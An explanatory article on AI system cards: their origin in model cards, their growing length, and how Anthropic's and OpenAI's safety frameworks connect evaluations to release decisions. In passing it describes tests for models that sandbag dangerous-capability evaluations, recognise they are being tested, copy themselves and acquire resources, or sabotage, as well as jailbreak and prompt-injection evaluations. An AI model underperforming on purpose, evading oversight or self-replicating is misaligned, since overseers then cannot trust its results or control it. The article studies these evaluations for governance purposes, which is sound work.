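# System cards and release decisions: do long published safety evaluations change what AI developers deploy?

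## What is a system card, and what would it mean for one to inform a release?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the tests it ran, the safeguards it added and its conclusions about safety. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish system cards for their most capable models. Google, Microsoft and others publish similar documents, some under other names. A system card is one of the main sources outsiders have on what the developer knew about a model when it released it. It is much harder to establish whether the card, or the testing behind it, influenced the release.

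### From the model card to the system card

The system card grew out of a shorter document called the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to every machine learning model they release. The proposal was a response to failures that came to light only after products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

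The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its core is the breakdown of results by group, and by combinations such as age and sex, because an average can hide poor results for some groups. One worked example covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. When it predicted a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

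Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for readers such as software developers building on a model, organisations considering whether to adopt it, policymakers, and people its errors might affect. A card was therefore meant mostly to inform the reader's decision about using the model. The developer's own decision came earlier, since a card was to accompany a model after "careful review" had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and recommended outside audits alongside it.

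The term "system card" came from Meta. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed documenting a whole system: its components, how they interact and how they use data. This is useful because the same model can be used in both a customer-service assistant and a coding tool. As tairc points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 essay from The AI Research Center, filters, monitoring and access to tools can also change the risk while the model stays the same. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented the idea to the public as a way of explaining services such as ranking and recommendation. Meta's cards were written for ordinary users, and *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 of them, covering feeds, search and, later, generative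 AI features, among other subjects.

OpenAI gave the term its present meaning in March 2023, when it appended a system card to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI credited the model card, Meta's system cards and its own earlier document on the risks of the image generator DALL·E 2. The GPT-4 card covers twelve areas of concern, including invented facts, weapons, cyberattacks and economic disruption. More than 50 outside experts tested the model, and OpenAI compared an early version, with minimal safety measures, to the version it launched. It also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content.

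The technical report that precedes the card covers exam scores, benchmark results and how OpenAI predicted the model's performance before training ended. OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction, citing competition and safety. So the report contains almost nothing on two subjects of the 2019 template, the model's construction and its training data, while risk, which was one section of the template, has its own document. A separate document was necessary because of a gap identified in *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of AI evaluations: the 2019 template predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

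Current system cards follow the pattern of the GPT-4 card but include more tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse), prompt injection (hostile instructions in material the model reads), mental health, and whether the models obey restrictions and avoid deceiving users. Developers use different names for these documents. Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report for one model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review *Gemini 4 Argon*, and Microsoft calls its equivalents Transparency Notes. Whatever its developer calls it, a document that reports a model's tests, safeguards and safety conclusions functions as a system card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared documents from five leading developers with the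 2019 proposal and found major differences in scope, depth and structure.

According to tairc, Anthropic describes its system cards as covering capabilities, safety evaluations and responsible-deployment decisions. Including deployment decisions is another change since 2019, when Mitchell and colleagues assumed that developers had already made them before anyone read a card.

### Frameworks, thresholds and tests

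A system card covers one model, or a few related ones. In it, the developer applies its *safety framework*, a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability that, under the framework, calls for stronger protection or a different kind of release. In the GPT-6.2 Astra card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities.

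A *risk report* has a wider scope and periodically assesses the danger from all of a developer's models together. For example, a developer might review every six months the combined risk from the models it sells and the models only its staff can use. A document tied to product launches may never cover the staff-only models.

*Safeguards* are measures that limit harm from a model, such as filters on requests, restrictions on who may use it, and protection of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic offers one underlying model as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, they differ in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

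To make clear what will happen after a given test, a developer needs a *decision rule* as well as a threshold. A decision rule states, before the result is known, which result leads to which release decision. For example: "If the model completes more than half of these hacking tasks, only vetted customers will get it." The biology results for Mythos 5.2 illustrate the lack of such a rule. In reviewing them, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold, but complained that readers could not tell how much higher a score would have had to be. When nobody has fixed the number in advance, outsiders have trouble telling whether the decision was based on the evidence or the evidence was only presented alongside it.

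Some tests come from an *external tester*, an organisation outside the developer that examines a model, usually before release and by agreement. GPT-4's external testers included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and other resources without human help. ARC found it ineffective at this. The reliability of that finding depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. ARC gave GPT-4 a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, but could not fine-tune it (train it further for the task). ARC also did not have the final version, which had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before it could reliably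 judge the model that OpenAI launched.

An *uplift trial* measures how much a model adds to a person's abilities. For example, two comparable groups of novices might attempt the same laboratory procedure, with only one group using the model. Developers also collect softer evidence by asking people to judge how much the model helped, without measuring it against a second group. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, according to the system card as quoted by thezvi, 13 of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days.

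### The range of release decisions

A *release decision* is the choice to release a model, restrict it, add safeguards to it, delay it, withhold it or withdraw it. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes to a need for more time to meet its safety standards, is the kind that attracts attention, but most others are less visible. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model that the company tested in medicinal chemistry and genomics, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards, which suggests that access depends on who is asking. OpenAI also found that its GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and adjusted which high-risk requests the models answer and which they refuse. A developer may also withdraw a model after release, for example because users have found a fault that its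 tests missed.

Developers also make decisions about a model at more than one point. OpenAI distinguishes research, in which models run in sealed-off environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work, and from external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A company might therefore restrict a model months before announcing it, so counting only cancelled launches will underestimate the influence of testing. It is also possible to overestimate that influence. An added filter is a real but small change to a release, and it does not prove that the developer was ready to stop the release.

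### Testing, publishing and length

Discussions of system cards often conflate three claims: that test results affect release decisions, that publishing the results affects them, and that publishing at length does. One of these can be true while another is false. A developer could test thoroughly and act on what it found without publishing anything, or it could publish several hundred pages about a launch whose date and form nobody had reconsidered.

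The best evidence that *testing* matters would be a dated record showing that a developer planned one release, received a test result, and then did something else. The evidence would be stronger still if the developer had written down a decision rule beforehand. Comparisons between versions provide more limited evidence. OpenAI describes how the experts' findings on early versions of GPT-4 informed retraining, monitoring and new automated tests before launch. This is good evidence that testing changed the product, though it is OpenAI's own account, and weaker evidence that testing affected whether to launch at all.

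Evidence that a system card did not inform a release would include a model that crossed a threshold and was released unchanged, tests that finished after the developer had committed to a release date, or a threshold that the developer moved once a model had reached it. The GPT-4 card contains a mild example of a finding that the developer did not follow. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up a race between developers and so weaken safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk, but OpenAI launched without doing so. It may have considered the forecast and given other factors more weight, so the episode shows only that the forecast was not decisive.

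Reassuring results are harder to interpret. If the tests find nothing alarming and the model is released on schedule, outsiders can't tell from the outcome whether the developer would have stopped for a bad result. Here too, the most useful thing an outsider could have is a decision rule set in advance, preferably by a company that has previously followed one to its own disadvantage.

Publishing results matters only if something goes differently from how it would have gone had the same results stayed inside the company. For example, staff who know that a result will be public may run a test they would otherwise have skipped, or fix a fault rather than describe it. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that teams might catch faults earlier if cards were a standard part of launches. Their example was a classifier of toxic comments. Some users discovered that its first version performed badly on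 text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The suggestion is a plausible conjecture, but supporting it would require internal records or staff testimony that the prospect of publication prompted a test or a repair.

The other route is through readers, who may find a weakness in a card and pressure the developer into changing its safeguards. If developers treated models with late or missing cards exactly as they treat other models, or did not respond to well-founded public criticism, that would be evidence against both routes. Simple comparisons between companies cannot show whether cards affect releases, because a cautious developer may be more likely both to publish cards and to restrict its models, without one causing the other.

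The claim about *length* is the hardest to test, because releases don't naturally occur with the same testing and the same commitment to publish but cards of different lengths. More capable models need more tests, which take more pages to report, so long cards and tight restrictions may appear together because both result from capability. Useful evidence for the claim would be a case in which an outsider found a detail in a long card that a summary would have left out, and the developer acted on it. Evidence against it would be short and long cards preceding similar decisions about similar models, or important findings going unnoticed because of the amount of material around them. Length is also hard to measure. Google had a 14-page card and a 217-page report for the same release, so a study's view of how much Google had disclosed would depend on which documents it counted.

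### The problem of timing

A system card published on the day of release comes too late to inform the decision to release, but the test results, internal drafts, and the developer's knowledge that a card would have to appear could have informed it. For GPT-4, there was plenty of time for testing to influence the decision. Training ended in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. The model launched in March 2023, with no time for the public to read the card beforehand.

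A published card can still affect later decisions. A developer may add safeguards to a model already on sale, widen or narrow access to it, or withdraw it, and criticism of one card may affect how the next model is tested. In a staged release, a few organisations get a model before everyone else, so a card published at the first stage could inform the wider release in the ordinary sense. Customers can also read a card before they adopt a model, which is close to the purpose Mitchell and colleagues intended. Showing that a published card influenced a release therefore requires a decision made after publication and a reason to think the developer would otherwise have decided differently.

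## How long are the documents, and what fills the pages?

System cards have grown quickly, and the longest are more than ten times the length of the shortest. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the documents that seven AI developers published with their leading models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was by far the longest, at 122 pages. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini was 31.5 pages.

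About a year later, both companies published cards roughly two and a half times as long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 317 numbered pages, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has 80, still about a quarter as many.

The growth has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, ran to 245 pages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, was about a third shorter than the June card. Google, by contrast, went from a 26-page safety report for Gemini 3 to 217 pages for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page without page numbers, so its length is available only as a word count from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection that condenses developers' documents into trading cards.

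| Developer | Model | Model released | Length of document | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 17 pages | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 14.5 pages | Future of Life Institute, from a printed web page |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 31.5 pages | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 122 pages | Future of Life Institute |
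| Google | Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 26 pages (safety report) | Figure usually quoted |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 245 pages | Contents list |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 160 pages | Figure usually quoted |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 pages | Printed page numbers |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80 pages | Printed page numbers |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | At least 210 pages | Contents list |
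| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 28,000 words | Free Systems |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 14-page card and 217-page safety report | Zvi Mowshowitz's review |

### Why counts of the same document differ

By their own page numbering, the Mythos Preview card has 245 pages and the Fable 5 card has 317, though people usually cite 244 and 319. Anthropic corrected both cards after publishing them, which may explain the differences.

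The length of "the GPT-5.6 card" is harder to state because the name could refer to any of three documents. OpenAI published the first before the models' general release and said in it that it planned to update the card for that release. The 77 pages often quoted for GPT-5.6 probably refer to this first version, since the one dated July 9 has 80. Four weeks later, OpenAI published *GPT-5.6* (2026), a separate card for updated models that kept the old names. OpenAI distinguishes the two sets of models as the July and August versions.

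Page counts are even less reliable for cards published on the web, and they mean little without the date of measurement. The count depends on the browser's print settings, and the text can change at any time. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month. It rewrote parts of the alignment discussion, removed a chart, corrected the model's health scores, and added appendices on two smaller models and a line of always-on agents. The card was therefore longer in October than at launch. OpenAI (2026) also added material on safeguards to its GPT-5.5 card on April 24, a day after publishing it.

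Developers also publish relevant material outside the system cards. Anthropic published a separate 25-page report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and Google's 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro linked to a 45-page paper on whether models can evade oversight. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the cyber findings in a technical blog post and the alignment risk in a supplementary report.

Word counts, unlike page counts, don't depend on layout. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards. The average system card had about 30,700 words, which would take about two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

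The average of 30,700 words must cover only the documents that Campsie and colleagues class as system cards, excluding the shorter model cards. Across all 22 documents, the total of 476,000 words works out to about 21,600 each, and at most 15 documents averaging 30,700 words would fit into that total. If the average covers exactly 15, the other seven average no more than about 2,200 words each.

Campsie and colleagues found that Anthropic's documents were the longest on average and that OpenAI's longest document in the collection was the Astra card. At 28,000 words, it is still shorter than the overall average, which suggests that Anthropic's documents raise that average a good deal. The online collection has since grown to 28 entries, but it lists each model separately, so Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have their own entries even though they share a card.

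### What fills a 317-page card

The contents list of the Fable 5 card shows how its pages are divided among topics. The table below compares it with the Anthropic cards that came before and after it. The first row is the chapter in which Anthropic applies its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Alignment* here means whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and *model welfare* concerns whether the model might have experiences or interests that matter morally.

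| Subject | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June | Fable 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-framework thresholds | 31 | 42 | 31 |
| Cyber | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Safety of agents | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Alignment | 91 | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 39 | 34 | 27 |
| Capabilities | 15 | 56 | 40 |
| Front matter, introduction and everything else | 45 | 25 | 18 |
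| Total | 245 | 317 | 210 |

The threshold chapter takes up 13% of the pages in the Fable 5 card. Part of it explains the process and updates an earlier risk report. The tests and conclusions on chemical and biological weapons fill 16 pages, and those on automated AI research fill 17, together about a tenth of the document.

The share is smaller still for the closest decision in the card. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The automated tests specific to that threshold take up about seven pages, or 2% of the card. They cover two tasks, designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered viral shells will still package genetic material. Some of the exercises run by people, described a few pages earlier, also bear on the judgement.

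Model welfare gets slightly more space than the thresholds. The welfare chapter has 34 pages, and a nine-page appendix summarises interviews with the model about topics such as its legal status and abusive users. The capabilities chapter is longer than either, with results on software engineering, mathematics, chart reading, legal work and many other tasks. Customers comparing products may want these results, but most of the results are not directly related to a threshold.

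Some pages outside the threshold chapter are also relevant to the release decision. The 119 pages on alignment include 36 on whether the assessment is reliable, which examine whether the model recognises that it is being tested, whether it could deliberately underperform on dangerous-capability tests (*sandbagging*), and whether its written reasoning can still help people monitor it. A model that sandbagged could score below a threshold that it actually exceeds, so these pages affect how far readers can trust the threshold results. The cyber chapter is relevant too, although the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that Anthropic's framework tracked cyber capabilities without setting a formal threshold for them. The full threshold chapter, the cyber chapter and the six pages on sandbagging total 60 pages, or 19% of the card.

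The number of pages on a subject is also a poor guide to its influence on the release. The Mythos Preview card has only seven pages on cyber, yet Anthropic gives the model's cyber capabilities as the main reason for not making it generally available. Anthropic says in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework. Anthropic also wrote that it always includes a section headed "Release decision process". The Mythos Preview card has one. The Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cards do not, though both describe how Anthropic assesses risk under its framework.

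A longer chapter also doesn't mean that the developer is more worried. Between June and September, Anthropic cut the alignment chapter from 119 pages to 49, which accounts for about two thirds of the difference in length between the two cards. Analyses of the model's internal workings shrank from about 20 pages to four. In the same period, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It discussed that change in a separate risk report in August, so some of the relevant reasoning probably moved there.

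OpenAI divides its pages differently. In the GPT-5.6 card, the chapter that applies its safety framework takes up 48 of the 80 pages, or 60%. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards get 11 pages each, for a total of 44 pages on dangerous capabilities and the measures against them. The Fable 5 card has 45 pages on the nearest equivalent topics, which are chemical and biological weapons, AI research and cybersecurity.

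OpenAI's 80-page card and Anthropic's 317-page card have about the same number of pages on the subjects most closely tied to thresholds. Most of the extra length in Anthropic's card is on other subjects. Its alignment chapter is seven times as long as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's card has no chapter on model welfare or general capability benchmarks. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi called OpenAI's card a light read by his standards and complained that it lacked much that an Anthropic card contains. The tables of contents support his complaint, but most of the missing material is not about thresholds.

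The most useful information about a threshold can also be very short, such as one table row showing how close a model came to it. In an appendix to the Astra card, OpenAI lists four biology tests, with each model's score beside the score that would indicate its "Critical" level. One test, a version of the viral-shell task, measures how well the model's ranking of the altered shells matches the true ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. Astra scored 0.528, and the indicative threshold is 0.600.

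### Are long reports an industry norm?

In July 2026 the researchers David Rein and Andy Jones discussed whether long reports are an industry norm, and Jones counted 77 pages for GPT-5.6. That summer, the latest documents from the four largest publishers varied too much in length to show such a norm, from 26 pages at Google through about 80 at OpenAI and 160 at Meta to more than 300 at Anthropic. They better supported the weaker claim that a leading developer normally publishes some kind of safety document. Google has since published 217 pages on Gemini 4 Argon, which strengthens the case for a norm of length, because three of the four have now published more than 150 pages on a single release. OpenAI has not, unless its web cards would run to that length in print.

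The norm is weaker outside that group. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that a 22-page technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had nothing on safety evaluations, and that a 12.5-page report from Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, had one page on them. It found no card for Grok 3, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the model's announcement reported no safety evaluations. By September 2026, the Free Systems collection included documents from nine developers, including DeepSeek and xAI. According to Campsie and colleagues, some of the documents reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful.

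In the institute's comparison, longer documents did not always cover more of the main risks. The institute recorded which documents reported tests in four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and scheming or misalignment. Anthropic's document (122 pages), OpenAI's (31.5) and Google's (17) covered all four. DeepSeek's report was longer than Google's card but covered none, and Meta's 14.5-page document mentioned two without giving any quantitative results. The comparison can't show much more about length and coverage, because it includes few documents and some are technical reports that were never meant as safety disclosures.

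Length is more closely related to depth. Anthropic devoted 16 pages to biological risk and reported more than ten evaluations, including an uplift trial on acquiring weapons. Google devoted three pages to it and reported three public benchmarks and some expert-led assessments. Anthropic's extra pages contained more evidence, some of it of a stronger kind.

Even this relationship doesn't hold when the detail is in another document. The institute rated both Anthropic's seven pages on cyberattacks and Google's three as highly detailed. Google had already described its tests in separate papers and could refer readers to them.

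A later scoring exercise found an even weaker connection between length and coverage. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models judge whether public documentation covered each item on a checklist in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. The majority verdict set each item's score, and safety items counted most toward the total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored about 80%, even though xAI, according to Campsie and colleagues, had not yet published extensive documentation for any model.

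The scoring method explains part of this result. Scores were based on blog posts and other public pages as well as cards, and weapons of mass destruction were worth five points however many tests a developer reported. Once a language model has judged an item "detailed", another 15 pages on it add nothing to the score. The score therefore measures whether a developer has addressed the expected subjects, and a competent summary can do as well as a long investigation. It does not measure whether either one supports the developer's safety conclusions.

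### Late and missing cards

Several developers have released prominent models without a card, and their explanations differ. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. It had described the release as experimental, although members of the public were already using the model. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Google regarded the model as a preview and promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available.

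In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers and did not plan a system card for it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate card. The company keeps a public web page of safety results, which in mid-2025 included nine models. The page covers harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and whether models follow instructions in the right order of priority. It can partly replace a card on those subjects, but it does not cover the dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework.

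xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, replied to critics that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not public at the time. A card followed in August. In this case the testing, if it took place as Hendrycks described, came before the release and the publication came after it.

The July 2026 report that Google had issued no card for Gemini 3.5 is harder to verify. The Free Systems collection lists Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026), with no Google model between them. This is consistent with the report but does not confirm it, because the collection also omits Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 245-page card.

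Other developers have published cards while access to their models was still limited, although Google gave its model's preview status as the reason for the delay in 2025. Anthropic issued the Mythos Preview card when only a limited set of partners could use the model, and described it as its first card for a model without general commercial release. OpenAI published its first GPT-5.6 card before general availability and replaced it afterwards.

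xAI's record has improved since Grok 4, although accounts differ on when. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card. It was not the first with a card, since Grok 4 had received one a year earlier. Mamirov and colleagues had also reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1, which dealt mainly with refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risks and training data.

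## How do developers decide on a release, and where does the card come in?

The people who approve a release at Anthropic and OpenAI work from internal reports. The system card comes at the end and publicly describes part of what those reports contain. Both companies set out this procedure in their safety frameworks, which began as voluntary policies. Laws in California, New York and the EU have since built on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

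### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic described its process in the Mythos Preview card. It first tests several *snapshots*, copies of the model saved at different points in training. It bases its conclusion on the versions it might release and on the trend across training. The evidence comes from automated tests, uplift trials, assessments by outside organisations, and experts who try to get dangerous help from the model.

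Automated tests are quick enough for Anthropic to run on many snapshots of a model, and it reports the highest score. It also runs them on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Exercises with people take longer. For Mythos Preview, the biology uplift trials and expert exercises provided the most realistic evidence on biological weapons, but Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot that its partners never received. It then used the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model.

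At Anthropic, specialists write up the findings and colleagues comment on them. The material then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy and determines how the new model changes the analysis in the latest risk report. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models.

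Risk reports need higher-level approval, from both the chief executive and the officer. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the company's directors. The board and the trust get a vote only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

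In this procedure, the system card is a place to publish an update. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, so a new model often arrives between reports. If the company publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new risks, in the system card or elsewhere. For a model that only staff use, the company has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The policy does not require a finished card before the model is used in either case.

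Anthropic also added an earlier check for Mythos Preview. It held a 24-hour alignment review before giving an early version to staff at large, the first time it had done so. Signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic was concerned that it might damage the company's own systems.

In earlier cards, Anthropic explained its procedure under the heading "Release decision process". In the Mythos Preview card, it renamed that section "RSP risk assessment process". It explained in a footnote that it had not released the model and that its risk assessment informs more than a single release decision, since it also informs choices such as whether and how to continue training. The card's introduction still uses the old title.

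Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so only the second reason can explain why their cards lack a section on the release. That reason fairly describes the purpose of a risk assessment, but a card can assess risk broadly and still include such a section.

### The rewrite of February 2026

The section title changed soon after the policy did. As GovAI recounts, the original 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, each pairing a level of capability with the protections it required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the pledge, opening with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

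Under those versions, Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular level. It said some tests could "rule out" a level, meaning that a poor score was good evidence that the model fell short of it, and others could "rule in" a level. Readers of a card could follow how a score led to a level and how that level led to a set of protections.

Anthropic had already relaxed parts of this structure in October 2024, when it stopped specifying tests in advance and asked instead for an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also began requiring full assessments every six months instead of every three, and dropped a requirement to use 1% of computing power for elicitation.

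These changes followed a review of the policy's first year. In the policy's public version history, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

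Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed the listed thresholds, but its main task is to judge the overall level of risk after safeguards. The new version dropped the unconditional pledge to pause, leaving two narrower commitments to delay that apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, these are models that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or that have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

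One of the two commitments applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own model. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. A model that is dangerous in biology but cannot automate AI research falls under neither commitment.

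In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. Under the current policy, it will "strongly consider" a pause even where neither commitment applies. Both statements keep the company's options open, but outsiders can't tell from them when it would pause.

Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to its staff, so Anthropic assessed the model under rules with no general pledge to pause. The timing is not evidence of motive, since a rewrite of this size takes time to prepare.

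### For and against the change

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that one company cannot control the total risk. If it stopped to build protections while others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself.

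The difficulty of measuring capabilities is also a practical argument for overall assessments. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. When nobody can say with confidence which side of a threshold a model is on, a policy that depends entirely on the threshold will lead to disputes about it, while an overall assessment can take the uncertainty into account.

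The risk reports introduced in version 3.0 also cover some models that only staff use, and Anthropic must use the reports to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic (2026) said one aim of the rewrite was to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

However, Anthropic gave up the pledge before it needed to. It says the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". A promise to stop is most valuable when keeping it would put the developer at a disadvantage, and the new policy removes the promise in advance for most such cases. Anthropic also says the policy succeeded in the past at forcing difficult work. It has replaced that pressure with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it explicitly says are not hard commitments.

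The remaining commitments are also hard for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic decides whether it has a clear lead and whether its rivals' precautions are strong, and it expects that it will often lack the information to know. Under the old policy, an outsider could have pointed to a breach if a model crossed a threshold and Anthropic released it without the required protections. It is much harder to show that a company was wrong to call its overall risk "low".

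The threshold for novel biological weapons shows how much wording matters. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, the model, like many others, already gave "significant help" to the people the threshold covered. Anthropic argued that this reading missed the danger the threshold was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text. It did so on 26 May, shortly before the Fable 5 card appeared. The threshold now concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

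The new wording is more specific and closer to what Anthropic had been testing. It also ruled out an interpretation under which the company had already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the problem before changing the text, but a threshold offers weak assurance about the next model if the company can rewrite it first. Anthropic has also revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February, and admits that the term has been hard to define.

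The strongest argument for the change is about measurement, because the old thresholds had become hard to apply regardless of what competitors did. That problem required better ways of handling uncertainty, but it did not by itself require Anthropic to drop the pledge. Anthropic could have kept the pledge for cases where it failed to show that a model was safe.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI has kept a closer link between thresholds and releases. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous biological threat.

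The process starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or tests by outside experts.

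If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the measures against each, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The group also considers what comparable models from other developers already make possible, and aims to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

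The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees those decisions. So even when the requirement for safeguards is firm, the executives responsible for the company's commercial success make the decision.

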